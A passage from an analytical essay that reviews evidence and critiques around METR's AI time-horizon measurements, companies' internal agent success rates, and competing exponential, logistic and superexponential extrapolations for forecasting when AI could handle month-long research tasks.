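Witkin begins with the tasks, which he considers contrived, and takes much of his evidence from METR itself. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of METR's paper, lists several ways in which the tasks differ from real ones. The AI doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone, rarely has to economise on a limited resource, and can usually recover from a mistake. Its surroundings change little unless it changes them. METR also scored the tasks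 longer than a minute on 16 "messiness" factors. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result.

Kwa and colleagues found that success was lower on the messier half of the tasks but didn't rise noticeably more slowly than on the cleaner half. That supports the claim that time horizons are shorter on real work and counts against the claim that they grow more slowly. The evidence is limited, though, because even the messiest tasks were fairly tidy. None scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, whereas Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

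Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied 97 of METR's original 170 tasks, have public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks that METR used and found public solutions for 11 of them. For another 10, the tasks themselves were public. METR's check on its newer task set suggests that the effect is modest. Removing the public tasks lowered Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by three-quarters of one doubling, which was an unusually large drop, but the horizon had doubled more than seven times since GPT-4.

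Witkin's most serious objection is to how METR measured human times. METR found its testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts. The 140 people made 563 attempts at HCAST tasks, which left roughly three successful timings for each task METR used. Witkin considers this sample far too small and unrepresentative to support claims about how long "humans" take. METR also paid the testers by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so most of them would have earned more by working slowly. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin also points out that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers on METR's own code, which suggests that a task METR records as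 five hours might take the right employee one hour.

METR accepts a good deal of this, since it recommends reading its time horizons as the hours a new hire or freelancer would need. It argues in its paper that even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of 10, the trend would still lead to AI that does days or weeks of human software work within a decade. Witkin replies that the size of the error varies with task length. If experts save little time on short tasks but a great deal on long ones, the true horizon has grown more slowly than the chart shows.

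Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the measured horizon doubled every 3.5 months. If experts needed the full recorded time for the shortest tasks but only a fifth of it for the longest, the doubling time would be 5 months. If they needed only an eighteenth for the longest, it would be nearly 8 months. Correcting for the reading time in Witkin's evidence would instead make the growth look faster, because a fixed reading delay inflates the recorded time of short tasks proportionally more than that of long ones.

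Finally, Witkin points out that METR calculated its error bars as if it knew the human times exactly, and he is confident that correct error bars would be enormous. When ErnestScribbler later included the uncertainty in the human times, the intervals around the horizons widened by 14%. This largely answers the objection about random error, but not the one about whom METR recruited, because a recalculation can't show how long people METR never hired would have taken.

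### Work that a program can't score

METR has also had people judge AI-written code. In August 2025, it reported on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The model's code passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the code that METR reviewed could be added to the project without further work. Typical problems were inadequate tests, missing documentation and poor code quality. METR later found that project maintainers would reject many solutions that pass SWE-bench, a popular benchmark of software fixes.

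Developers can repair code that nearly works, but research also requires judgement about what is worth doing. Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that test this judgement to METR's November 2026 update. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

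The same update contains evidence of rapid improvement. METR rated newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". These ratings rank models but don't measure the gaps between them, so they can't be turned into a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to check.

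Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. This is good evidence that high benchmark scores don't yet amount to competent research work. But the test has a similar limitation. Epoch AI ran it once, on models from a single period, so it doesn't measure growth.

Progress on such work might be slower because reinforcement learning is easy to apply when a program can check the answers and hard to apply when the task is to choose a research direction. Epoch AI gives this as a reason the acceleration it found may not be general. If developers keep improving models mainly on tasks that can be scored automatically, the time horizons on METR's chart could continue indefinitely to grow faster than models' ability to do research.

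### Trials with working developers

Another approach is to measure whether people get more done with AI. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI allowed, although they believed afterwards that it had saved them time. The best models of the time had horizons of about an hour on METR's own tasks, so a model's horizon may be a poor guide to how much it helps someone who already knows a project well.

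The result is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter of 2025–26, describes a follow-up in which newer models appeared to speed developers up. METR no longer trusts the method to measure the gain reliably. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they didn't want to do them without it, which would make the measured gain too small. Many also ran several agents at once, so the time spent on each task no longer reflected how much they got done.

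The change from a slowdown to a speed-up in about a year is some evidence that gains in time horizon carry over to real projects, but we can't infer from it how quickly they do. A trial of this kind measures how much AI helps a person, whereas the time horizon measures what AI can do alone.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

The AI companies have better data, because they can see how often agents finish the tasks their researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company measures this. An AI classifier judges whether an agent succeeded at a task. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a human would have needed and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome. Success and length are therefore both estimates, whereas METR scores results with a program and has at least one human timing for most tasks.

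OpenAI announced that, by these measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the preceding six months, however, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention.

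In November, OpenAI published a second report, with an updated method and success rates for agents working without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates in the first two rows below. The other two rows are a rough conversion into horizons, using METR's logistic curve and treating every task in a group as having the same length, the geometric midpoint of the group's range (2.8 hours and 5.7 hours).

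| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% time horizon inside OpenAI grew somewhat more slowly than the one on METR's tasks, which doubled every 3.6 months, and the 80% horizon hardly grew. The 80% horizon lagged because the odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones between March and October. This made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallow curve reaches 80% only on very short tasks.

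Two groups of tasks are a weak basis for estimating a slope, and the 80% horizon is especially uncertain because it is far shorter than any task in either group. If the slope instead stayed at the value typical of METR's data, where the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the October figures imply that both horizons doubled every 3.3 to 4 months, in line with METR's chart. The same published success rates are therefore compatible with an 80% horizon that grew at the usual pace or one that barely grew, depending on what one assumes about tasks that neither group contains.

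Success rates also varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. To automate its research, a company would need agents that can do both kinds of work.

Google has described its progress more cautiously than OpenAI has. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a model released that autumn, concludes that AI research and development as a whole has not accelerated significantly, although some components are being automated with humans still involved. A model could have a long time horizon on individual tasks without significantly speeding up overall research and development, because the parts of a project that people still do can delay the rest.

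### Naam's comparison with the forecasts

Shortly after OpenAI's second report, the writer Ramez Naam compared the companies' data with the best-known projections. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that the projections greatly overestimate the length of task AI can handle in real research. He uses 80% horizons throughout:

| Projected horizon | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's |
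|---|---|---|
| Index score of a matching model, converted into a horizon | 33 times as long | 41 times |
| Best model on 1 September 2026, converted in the same way | 133 times | 177 times |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |

The second row starts from a projected horizon of 26.7 hours, so Naam's internal horizons must be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes implied by its October success rates. Naam also reports that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. So he claims both that real-work horizons are shorter and that they are falling further behind.

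In an addendum he addresses three criticisms, one of which is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong starting point. His projections convert index scores into time horizons, with about five points on the index corresponding to one doubling of the time horizon. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so the conversion would have to be off by about 25 points to explain the whole gap. The leading score rose by about that much between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2, so a conversion error is unlikely to explain the gap on its own. But METR's 80% horizons may be wrong by a factor of ten, as Moss estimated, and an error that large would explain more than three of the five doublings.

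The gap is smaller without the index, but it remains. Opus 4.6, a model from February, has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. That is nearly six times Naam's figure for OpenAI almost seven months later, when the company had better models.

The criticism that Anthropic may be far ahead does little to weaken the ratios of 33 and 41, because Naam matched those projections to the models in question. It matters more for whether OpenAI and Google represent the frontier. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But "leading" meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude provided some of the ratings, so the figure can't be compared with OpenAI's success rates. METR separately estimated that Anthropic's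 models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible in a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. Until Anthropic publishes success rates by task length, outsiders can't tell whether its internal horizon is much longer than OpenAI's.

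The third criticism is that some real tasks are impossible, and it is a strong one for the 80% horizon. Researchers sometimes ask for things nobody could deliver, perhaps because an experiment can't work or the agent lacks access to something it needs. A model might have a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour on tasks that can be done. If 15% of the tasks it receives are impossible at every length, its measured 80% horizon falls to 12 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only to 3 hours 20 minutes. With 20% impossible tasks, it could never reach 80% success, however good it was.

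But a constant share of impossible tasks would shorten the 80% horizon by the same factor at every date, leaving the true doubling time unchanged. The slow growth Naam describes would require a rising share of impossible tasks, or a curve-fitting method that distorts the trend.

The difference in units may explain as much of the gap as any of these criticisms. METR measures tasks by how long they take capable people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the company's code, those researchers would get more done in an hour. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and at that ratio a horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes in employee time would be 11 to 40 hours in METR's unit. The top of that range matches the working week that GPT-6 Astra reportedly manages on METR's longer tasks. The ratio comes from a small comparison on METR's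 own code, so it can only indicate how large the effect might be.

A difference in units would reconcile METR's measurements with OpenAI's, but a forecast that ignored the difference would still need correcting. Forecasters who set the threshold for automated research at a month-long project usually mean a month for people who do such projects for a living, so they would have to divide METR's horizons by roughly 5 to 18 before comparing them with the threshold.

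### A later date or a slower trend

The two claims have very different consequences for such a threshold. The table below shows how long it would take to reach a 160-hour horizon, about a month of work, from several starting points in autumn 2026.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Time to reach 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (METR's tasks, 50% success) | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 2 hours 13 minutes (OpenAI's tasks, 50%) | 3.6 months | 22 months |
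| 2 hours 13 minutes (OpenAI's tasks, 50%) | 5 months | 31 months |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's tasks, 80%) | 3.6 months | 33 months |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's tasks, 80%) | 19 months | over 14 years |

If the usual doubling time holds, starting from the much lower horizons inside OpenAI delays the date by one to slightly more than two years. Naam's 33-fold gap alone would delay it by about 18 months. A delay of one to two years is a substantial correction to a forecast for 2027, but someone worried about AI in 2027 would probably also be worried in 2029. Only the last row would change the forecast fundamentally, and it relies on the 80% doubling time, which is the least certain number in the OpenAI data.

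There is good evidence that horizons are shorter on real work. Models succeeded less often on messier tasks and when humans reviewed their work. OpenAI's internal horizons are also lower than METR's, but this is weaker evidence because a difference in units could explain much or all of the gap at 50% success. The exact ratio matters less than it might appear, because horizons vary between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure beyond software, and METR summarises the result as similar exponential trends at different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

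That study and the similar pace of improvement on METR's messier tasks are also some evidence against slower growth. But neither includes much work that depends on judgement, where slower growth seems most likely. The OpenAI figures come from real research, but they cover only seven months, and the company warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The success rates understate the improvement if researchers gave better agents harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if they learned to pick tasks that agents are good at. OpenAI could separate these effects by giving each new model the same sample of past requests and having researchers judge the results.

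## Which curve to draw through the points

A forecaster who accepts METR's measurements still has to decide how to extrapolate from them. The horizons so far lie close to a straight line on a log plot, but a curve that bends slightly upwards, or one that is about to flatten, would fit almost as well. These curves can give dates many years apart for reaching a given horizon.

### Linear, exponential and S-shaped curves

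Kwa and colleagues compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves for the leading models released between 2019 and early 2025. A hyperbolic curve speeds up until it becomes infinite on a particular date. The linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly. The exponential curve had an R² of at least 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. It fitted this well even though it has only two adjustable numbers, a starting level and a growth rate.

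The researchers decided against more flexible curves because they had only 12 leading models. A double exponential, for example, includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it will always fit at least as well. With so few points, any improvement may come only from fitting noise.

An S-shaped (logistic) curve grows almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. METR doesn't use one because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and without a slowdown, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. When an exponential has reached a horizon of *h*, a logistic curve with the same early growth and a ceiling of *K* has reached *h*/(1 + *h*/*K*), which is nearly the same if *h* is much smaller than *K*.

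| Exponential | Ceiling of 24 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 58 minutes | 59 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 12 hours | 8 hours | 10.7 hours | 11.9 hours |
| 100 hours | 19 hours | 50 hours | 91 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 23 hours | 91 hours | 500 hours |

Nobody could tell these curves apart at one hour. Even when the exponential reaches 12 hours, the curve that levels off at 24 hours gives 8, which is well inside the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 (about 5 hours to over 60). Newer models reportedly complete tasks that take a working week, which rules out the 24-hour ceiling but is little evidence for or against the other two.

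*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the blogger and computational physicist titotal (2025), gives a real example. The second of the two forecasting methods behind *AI 2027* fitted a logistic curve to models' scores on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks on which the forecasters thought the best human would score 1.5. When titotal let a computer choose the curve's ceiling, the models' scores were already close to it. The forecasters had assumed a ceiling of 2.0, and reported that anything between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. But all of those ceilings are above 1.5, and with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve would never have reached the best human's score.

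An S-curve may well be right in the long run. Until growth slows, though, a forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from evidence outside the trend data, such as the supply of chips or electricity.

### From 12 hours to a month and a year

On an exponential curve, the wait until the horizon reaches a target is the number of doublings needed, log₂(target ÷ starting horizon), multiplied by the doubling time. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. From there, reaching a work-month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings, and reaching a work-year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4.

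Kwa and colleagues chose the work-month as their target for two reasons. An AI that outperformed most knowledgeable people who had a month for each task could probably write large applications, found companies and make scientific discoveries. New employees also need roughly a month to become useful, so such an AI might be able to learn the context of a project as they do.

The table uses METR's original doubling time of seven months, the 4.3 months it measured for the period since 2023, and the latest reported figure of 3.6 months. The last column shows the delay if the true starting horizon was 1.2 hours instead of 12, an error of 3.3 doublings.

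| Doubling time | 167 hours | 2,000 hours | Delay from a tenfold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 27 months (May 2028) | 52 months (June 2030) | 23 months |
| 4.3 months | 16 months (June 2027) | 32 months (October 2028) | 14 months |
| 3.6 months | 14 months (April 2027) | 27 months (May 2028) | 12 months |

For the work-month, a tenfold error in the starting level matters about as much as, or more than, the choice between the slowest and fastest growth rates. The growth rate matters more for more distant targets. Kwa and colleagues illustrated this with OpenAI's o1, whose horizon of 39 minutes put it about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, from a work-month. Halving the starting horizon would have added 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would have added 4.8.

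Their central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval covered only measurement error. It left out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the trend applies to real work, which they considered the larger part of their uncertainty.

The first year of later measurements showed faster growth than a seven-month doubling time predicts. On METR's 228-task set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. A year of growth from 60 minutes gives 3.3 hours at a doubling time of seven months, 6.9 hours at 4.3 months and 10 hours at 3.6 months. METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and even its most heavily adjusted figure, a little over 5 hours, was above the seven-month projection.

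The next comparison, for September 2026, is less informative. The three rates give task lengths of 24, 37 and 46 hours, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly manages a working week of about 40 hours, which is closer to the two faster rates. But 24 and 40 hours are less than one doubling apart, the starting figure could be wrong by more than that, and Kinniment and colleagues had added longer tasks to the test in the meantime. The work-month should be a better comparison, because the slow rate puts it about a year later than the other two do.

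### The case for growth that speeds up

If an AI could do every task that human experts can, however long, with a success rate of at least 80%, its 80% time horizon would be infinite, because its success rate wouldn't fall below 80% at any task length. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so Kwa and colleagues concluded that if anyone ever builds such a system, the long-term trend must be faster than exponential.

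The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that later doublings of task length should be easier than earlier ones. It says that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. Once a model has learned these skills, it can apply them again and again.

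titotal doubts this. There are far more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks than for long ones, and language models depend on examples. An amateur who follows tutorials can perhaps do a week-long programming job, whereas a year-long one needs somebody with years of experience. titotal also finds the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable because, taken literally, it would refer to a task that a person could finish only with infinite time.

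The AI Futures Project replies that an infinite horizon only means being able to do any task that people can do, however long. It expects an AI much better than people to manage this, partly because the AI would have more time and computing power to recover from mistakes on longer tasks. It compares such an AI to a human programmer running 100 times faster, who could make 100 attempts at a task in the time an ordinary programmer needs for one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the programmer can recognise a success, the chance of finishing the task is 87%. The group allows that the AI's success rate might fall below 80% on extremely long tasks, in which case the horizon would be enormous but finite.

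The argument about infinity, even if correct, only describes how the curve must end if such an AI arrives. It isn't evidence that one will arrive, and it doesn't show where the curve starts to bend. Horizons could double at a steady pace until they reached several months, and only then rise faster. Lifland considers a late bend conceivable but expects a substantial one between weeks and months, a range METR's measurements have only just reached. He bases this expectation on his experience of coding projects.

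### The curve in AI 2027

The original timelines model for *AI 2027* gave a weight of about 45% to a superexponential curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. It started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*)/0.1 months.

As *n* grows, the total approaches 45 months but never exceeds it.

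| Doublings | 80% horizon reached | Time at a constant 4.5 months | Time with each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 23 months | 18 months |
| 10 | 256 hours | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20 | 262,000 hours | 90 months | 40 months |
| 40 | 275 billion hours | 180 months | 44 months |

With April 2025 as its starting point, the curve becomes infinite around the start of 2029, so it passes any threshold before then. The two forecasters' targets differ by a factor of 80. Raising the threshold by that much delays the crossing by 28 months if the doubling time is constant, but by less than 8 months on this curve.

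titotal objected that the assumption largely fixed the answer. The date of infinity is the first doubling time divided by the rate of shrinkage, and the starting horizon doesn't appear in that formula at all. A model with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach infinity on the same day. When a Reddit user reran the whole simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The forecasters had also given little reason for choosing 10% and had attached no uncertainty to it. With 5% the wait for infinity would be 90 months, and with 15% it would be 30.

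The model also sped up every curve to allow for AI's help with research, which shortened the forecast further and made even the version labelled exponential bend upwards. titotal ran this adjustment backwards in time and found that it implied a much larger gain from AI since 2022 than the 3 to 30% that one of the forecasters had estimated.

The AI Futures Project accepted that this second problem was a bug, which had made the median date nine months too early. It rejected the nanosecond objection because the doubling time should depend on how capable the models are. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doubling from 15 nanoseconds would have taken about 16 years, and task length would have taken more than 160 years to grow from there to infinity.

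That is a good answer to the objection about the starting horizon, but the date still depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the group has little evidence for that number. It concedes that its original reasoning was underdeveloped and that the recent speed-up in METR's data is weak support, but still says it should have given the superexponential curve a probability above 45% because of the conceptual arguments. When Lifland estimated how much easier later doublings would be, his answers implied that the doubling time would shrink by about 7% per doubling for tasks between hours and weeks long, and by 30% between weeks and years. The group chose a central value of 8% for its next model.

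Correcting all the errors that titotal and another critic found and making a few smaller changes moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 in the version of the model that extrapolates time horizons. The probability of having one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

### Six continuations of the same data

titotal also fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They were nearly indistinguishable over the measured period. By 2030, one had become infinite and the other had reached a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, without endorsing any of them, to show how far a plausible story could move the date. The dates below are for 80% horizons.

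| Story | Horizon of 1.5 months | Horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The 2024–25 pace is the new normal | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

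The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique. Some of the stories rely on ignoring particular points, such as the earliest models, so they don't all fit the full record equally well.

The two fastest projections have since failed. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026, and nothing METR has reported since comes near an 80% horizon of 1.5 months. An early sign came in August 2025, when *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gave GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes. A commenter replied that the superexponential line on *AI 2027*'s published graph showed four hours for the end of that year. In December, GPT-5.2 reached about 66 minutes, with an interval of 32 to 132 minutes. Lifland had told titotal that the graph was only a rough illustration and didn't come from the simulations, so the miss is stronger evidence against the published line than against the model.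 A superexponential curve whose doubling times shrink more slowly would still be compatible with the data.

### From even odds to 99% success

A date for reaching a month-long horizon also depends on the success rate. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert one rate into another. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time. Its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then

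p = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

where *T* is the 50% horizon. An agent with even odds of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Solving for *t* puts the 80% horizon at 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about a third. The 90% horizon is about a seventh as long, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

The model also gives a reason for exponential growth. Suppose a task has *n* steps and an error at any step ruins it. With an error rate of 1% per step, an agent has even odds of getting through 69 steps. Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles that to 138. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that error rates typically fall as a power of training compute, so if compute grows exponentially, the error rate falls by a constant proportion each year and the horizon grows exponentially. On this account, the horizon would level off if the error rate hit a floor. Its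 growth could become superexponential if agents got so good at repairing mistakes that a single error no longer ended the attempt.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, came fairly close to the predicted ratio. Later models have been further from it, based on figures that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* takes from METR's data file.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon on Ord's model | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
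|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 1/4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes | 1/6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes | 1/5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes | 1/10 |

The intervals are wide enough that most of these gaps could be chance, but all four are in the same direction. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant failure rate after Gus Hamilton analysed the data with a Weibull curve, which amounts to p = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*). If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if *k* is lower, the rate falls as the task goes on. Every model had a *k* significantly below 1, typically around 0.6, which puts the 80% horizon at about 15% of the 50% horizon. This is close to the results for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

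The failure rate may fall because an agent that gets through the early steps has understood the task. It could also fall because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Even if each task had a constant failure rate, agents would tend to fail the hard ones sooner, and the average rate across the remaining attempts would drop.

For people, *k* was about 0.37. A person with the same 50% horizon as an AI would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

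Hamilton also found that *k* had hardly changed as models improved. If it stays constant, the horizons for all success rates grow at the same pace. Kwa and colleagues had found similar doubling times for two success rates, 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%. The ratio of one tenth for Opus 4.6 seems to break this pattern, but may be partly noise. When METR compared ways of predicting results on unseen tasks, a logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best.

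The 99% horizon is almost unknown. METR's logistic curve fits only slightly better than the Weibull, but its 99% horizon is 20 times as long. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, which take 16 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and 30 months if it doubles every seven. Companies that need near-certain success can't get a useful date from the present data, whichever growth rate they assume.

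### Where to start the line

The growth rate depends on which models the forecaster includes. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, and at that rate a 12-hour horizon would grow to a work-month in about 24 months. It would take about 16 months at the rate since 2023 (131 days) and about 11 months at the rate since 2024 (89 days).

A long record makes it harder to mistake one good year for a change of trend. But the oldest models could do almost nothing except single-step tasks lasting up to 30 seconds, so their horizons were measured with a different kind of test. The AI Futures Project gives much less weight to models before GPT-3.5 for this reason.

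Starting the curve in 2023 is also a problem, because some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 was unusually easy. In those years, leading models crossed most of the range of task lengths from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises. This can't fully explain the faster trend, because the horizon grew from 1 hour to 12 in the following year, doubling every 3.3 months.

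METR dates each model by its public release, which could also exaggerate recent growth. titotal notes that OpenAI reportedly released GPT-4 seven months after finishing its pre-training, while xAI released Grok 3 after about one. If that change were typical, two models released 24 months apart would have finished pre-training 30 months apart, and a doubling time of four months by release date would be five months by the end of pre-training.

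The most important question about the recent trend is whether it came from a one-off increase in spending on reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues raised this possibility in 2025. Training models to carry out long sequences of actions might have sped up progress permanently, or developers might have been collecting the easiest gains. When reinforcement learning took about 1% of a training budget, a developer could increase it a hundredfold while only doubling the total. Once it takes half the budget, another hundredfold increase requires a total budget about fifty times larger. If the gains came from that rapid expansion, progress should slow when the expansion ends.

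In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) saw only a modest effect as of August 2025. He had thought much larger reinforcement learning runs might produce horizons of eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Five months later, METR's new task set gave 89 days for the period since 2024, so estimates from such short windows can change a lot with a few new models and tasks.

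No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, which is evidence against a brief boost, although such a boost could have faded as another cause of faster progress replaced it. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that the roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic began after October 2025 and probably came mostly from AI doing research, though METR says that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that part of the speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier. If that effect is now fading while help from AI grows, the two changes could offset each other and leave a fairly straight line.

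AI could also make growth superexponential by speeding up AI research. This reason is separate from the argument about infinite horizons and could take effect much sooner. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A line fitted to all models since 2024 would be slow to show such a change. A forecaster who wants to detect it has to rely on the few models released since October 2025, which include those whose horizons METR has found hardest to measure.

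## What drives the trends and what could bend them

When the data points don't show whether a trend will hold, slow down or speed up, a forecaster can look at its causes. Developers have built better models by spending more on chips and the electricity to run them, finding more and better training data, hiring researchers, and letting models compute for longer on each task. All of these inputs have limits, which could slow the trends. AI's own contribution to research could speed them up, and METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed evidence so far that it already does.

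### Spending

The cost of frontier training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, which accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in training compute. Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure has grown faster, by roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2023, and reached an annual rate of about $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The table projects the $40 billion forward at three growth rates.

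| Growth per year | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 times | $170 billion | $740 billion | $3.2 trillion | $14 trillion | $59 trillion |
| 3.5 times | $140 billion | $490 billion | $1.7 trillion | $6 trillion | $21 trillion |
| 2 times | $80 billion | $160 billion | $320 billion | $640 billion | $1.3 trillion |

The US economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so the top row is impossible by 2031 and implausible by 2030. If no company can spend more than $1 trillion a year, growth of 4.3-fold a year has to end within 2.2 years, in late 2028. A ceiling ten times higher would postpone that by only 1.6 years.

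Revenue has helped to pay for the chips. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026 to date. Total revenue growth could accelerate like this even if no company's own growth rate rose. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share rises. For example, if one company has 80% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year while another has 20% and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second. Tenfold growth can't last long, since three years of it would take a company's annual revenue from $30 billion to roughly the annual output of the whole US economy.

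### Chips, electricity, text and researchers

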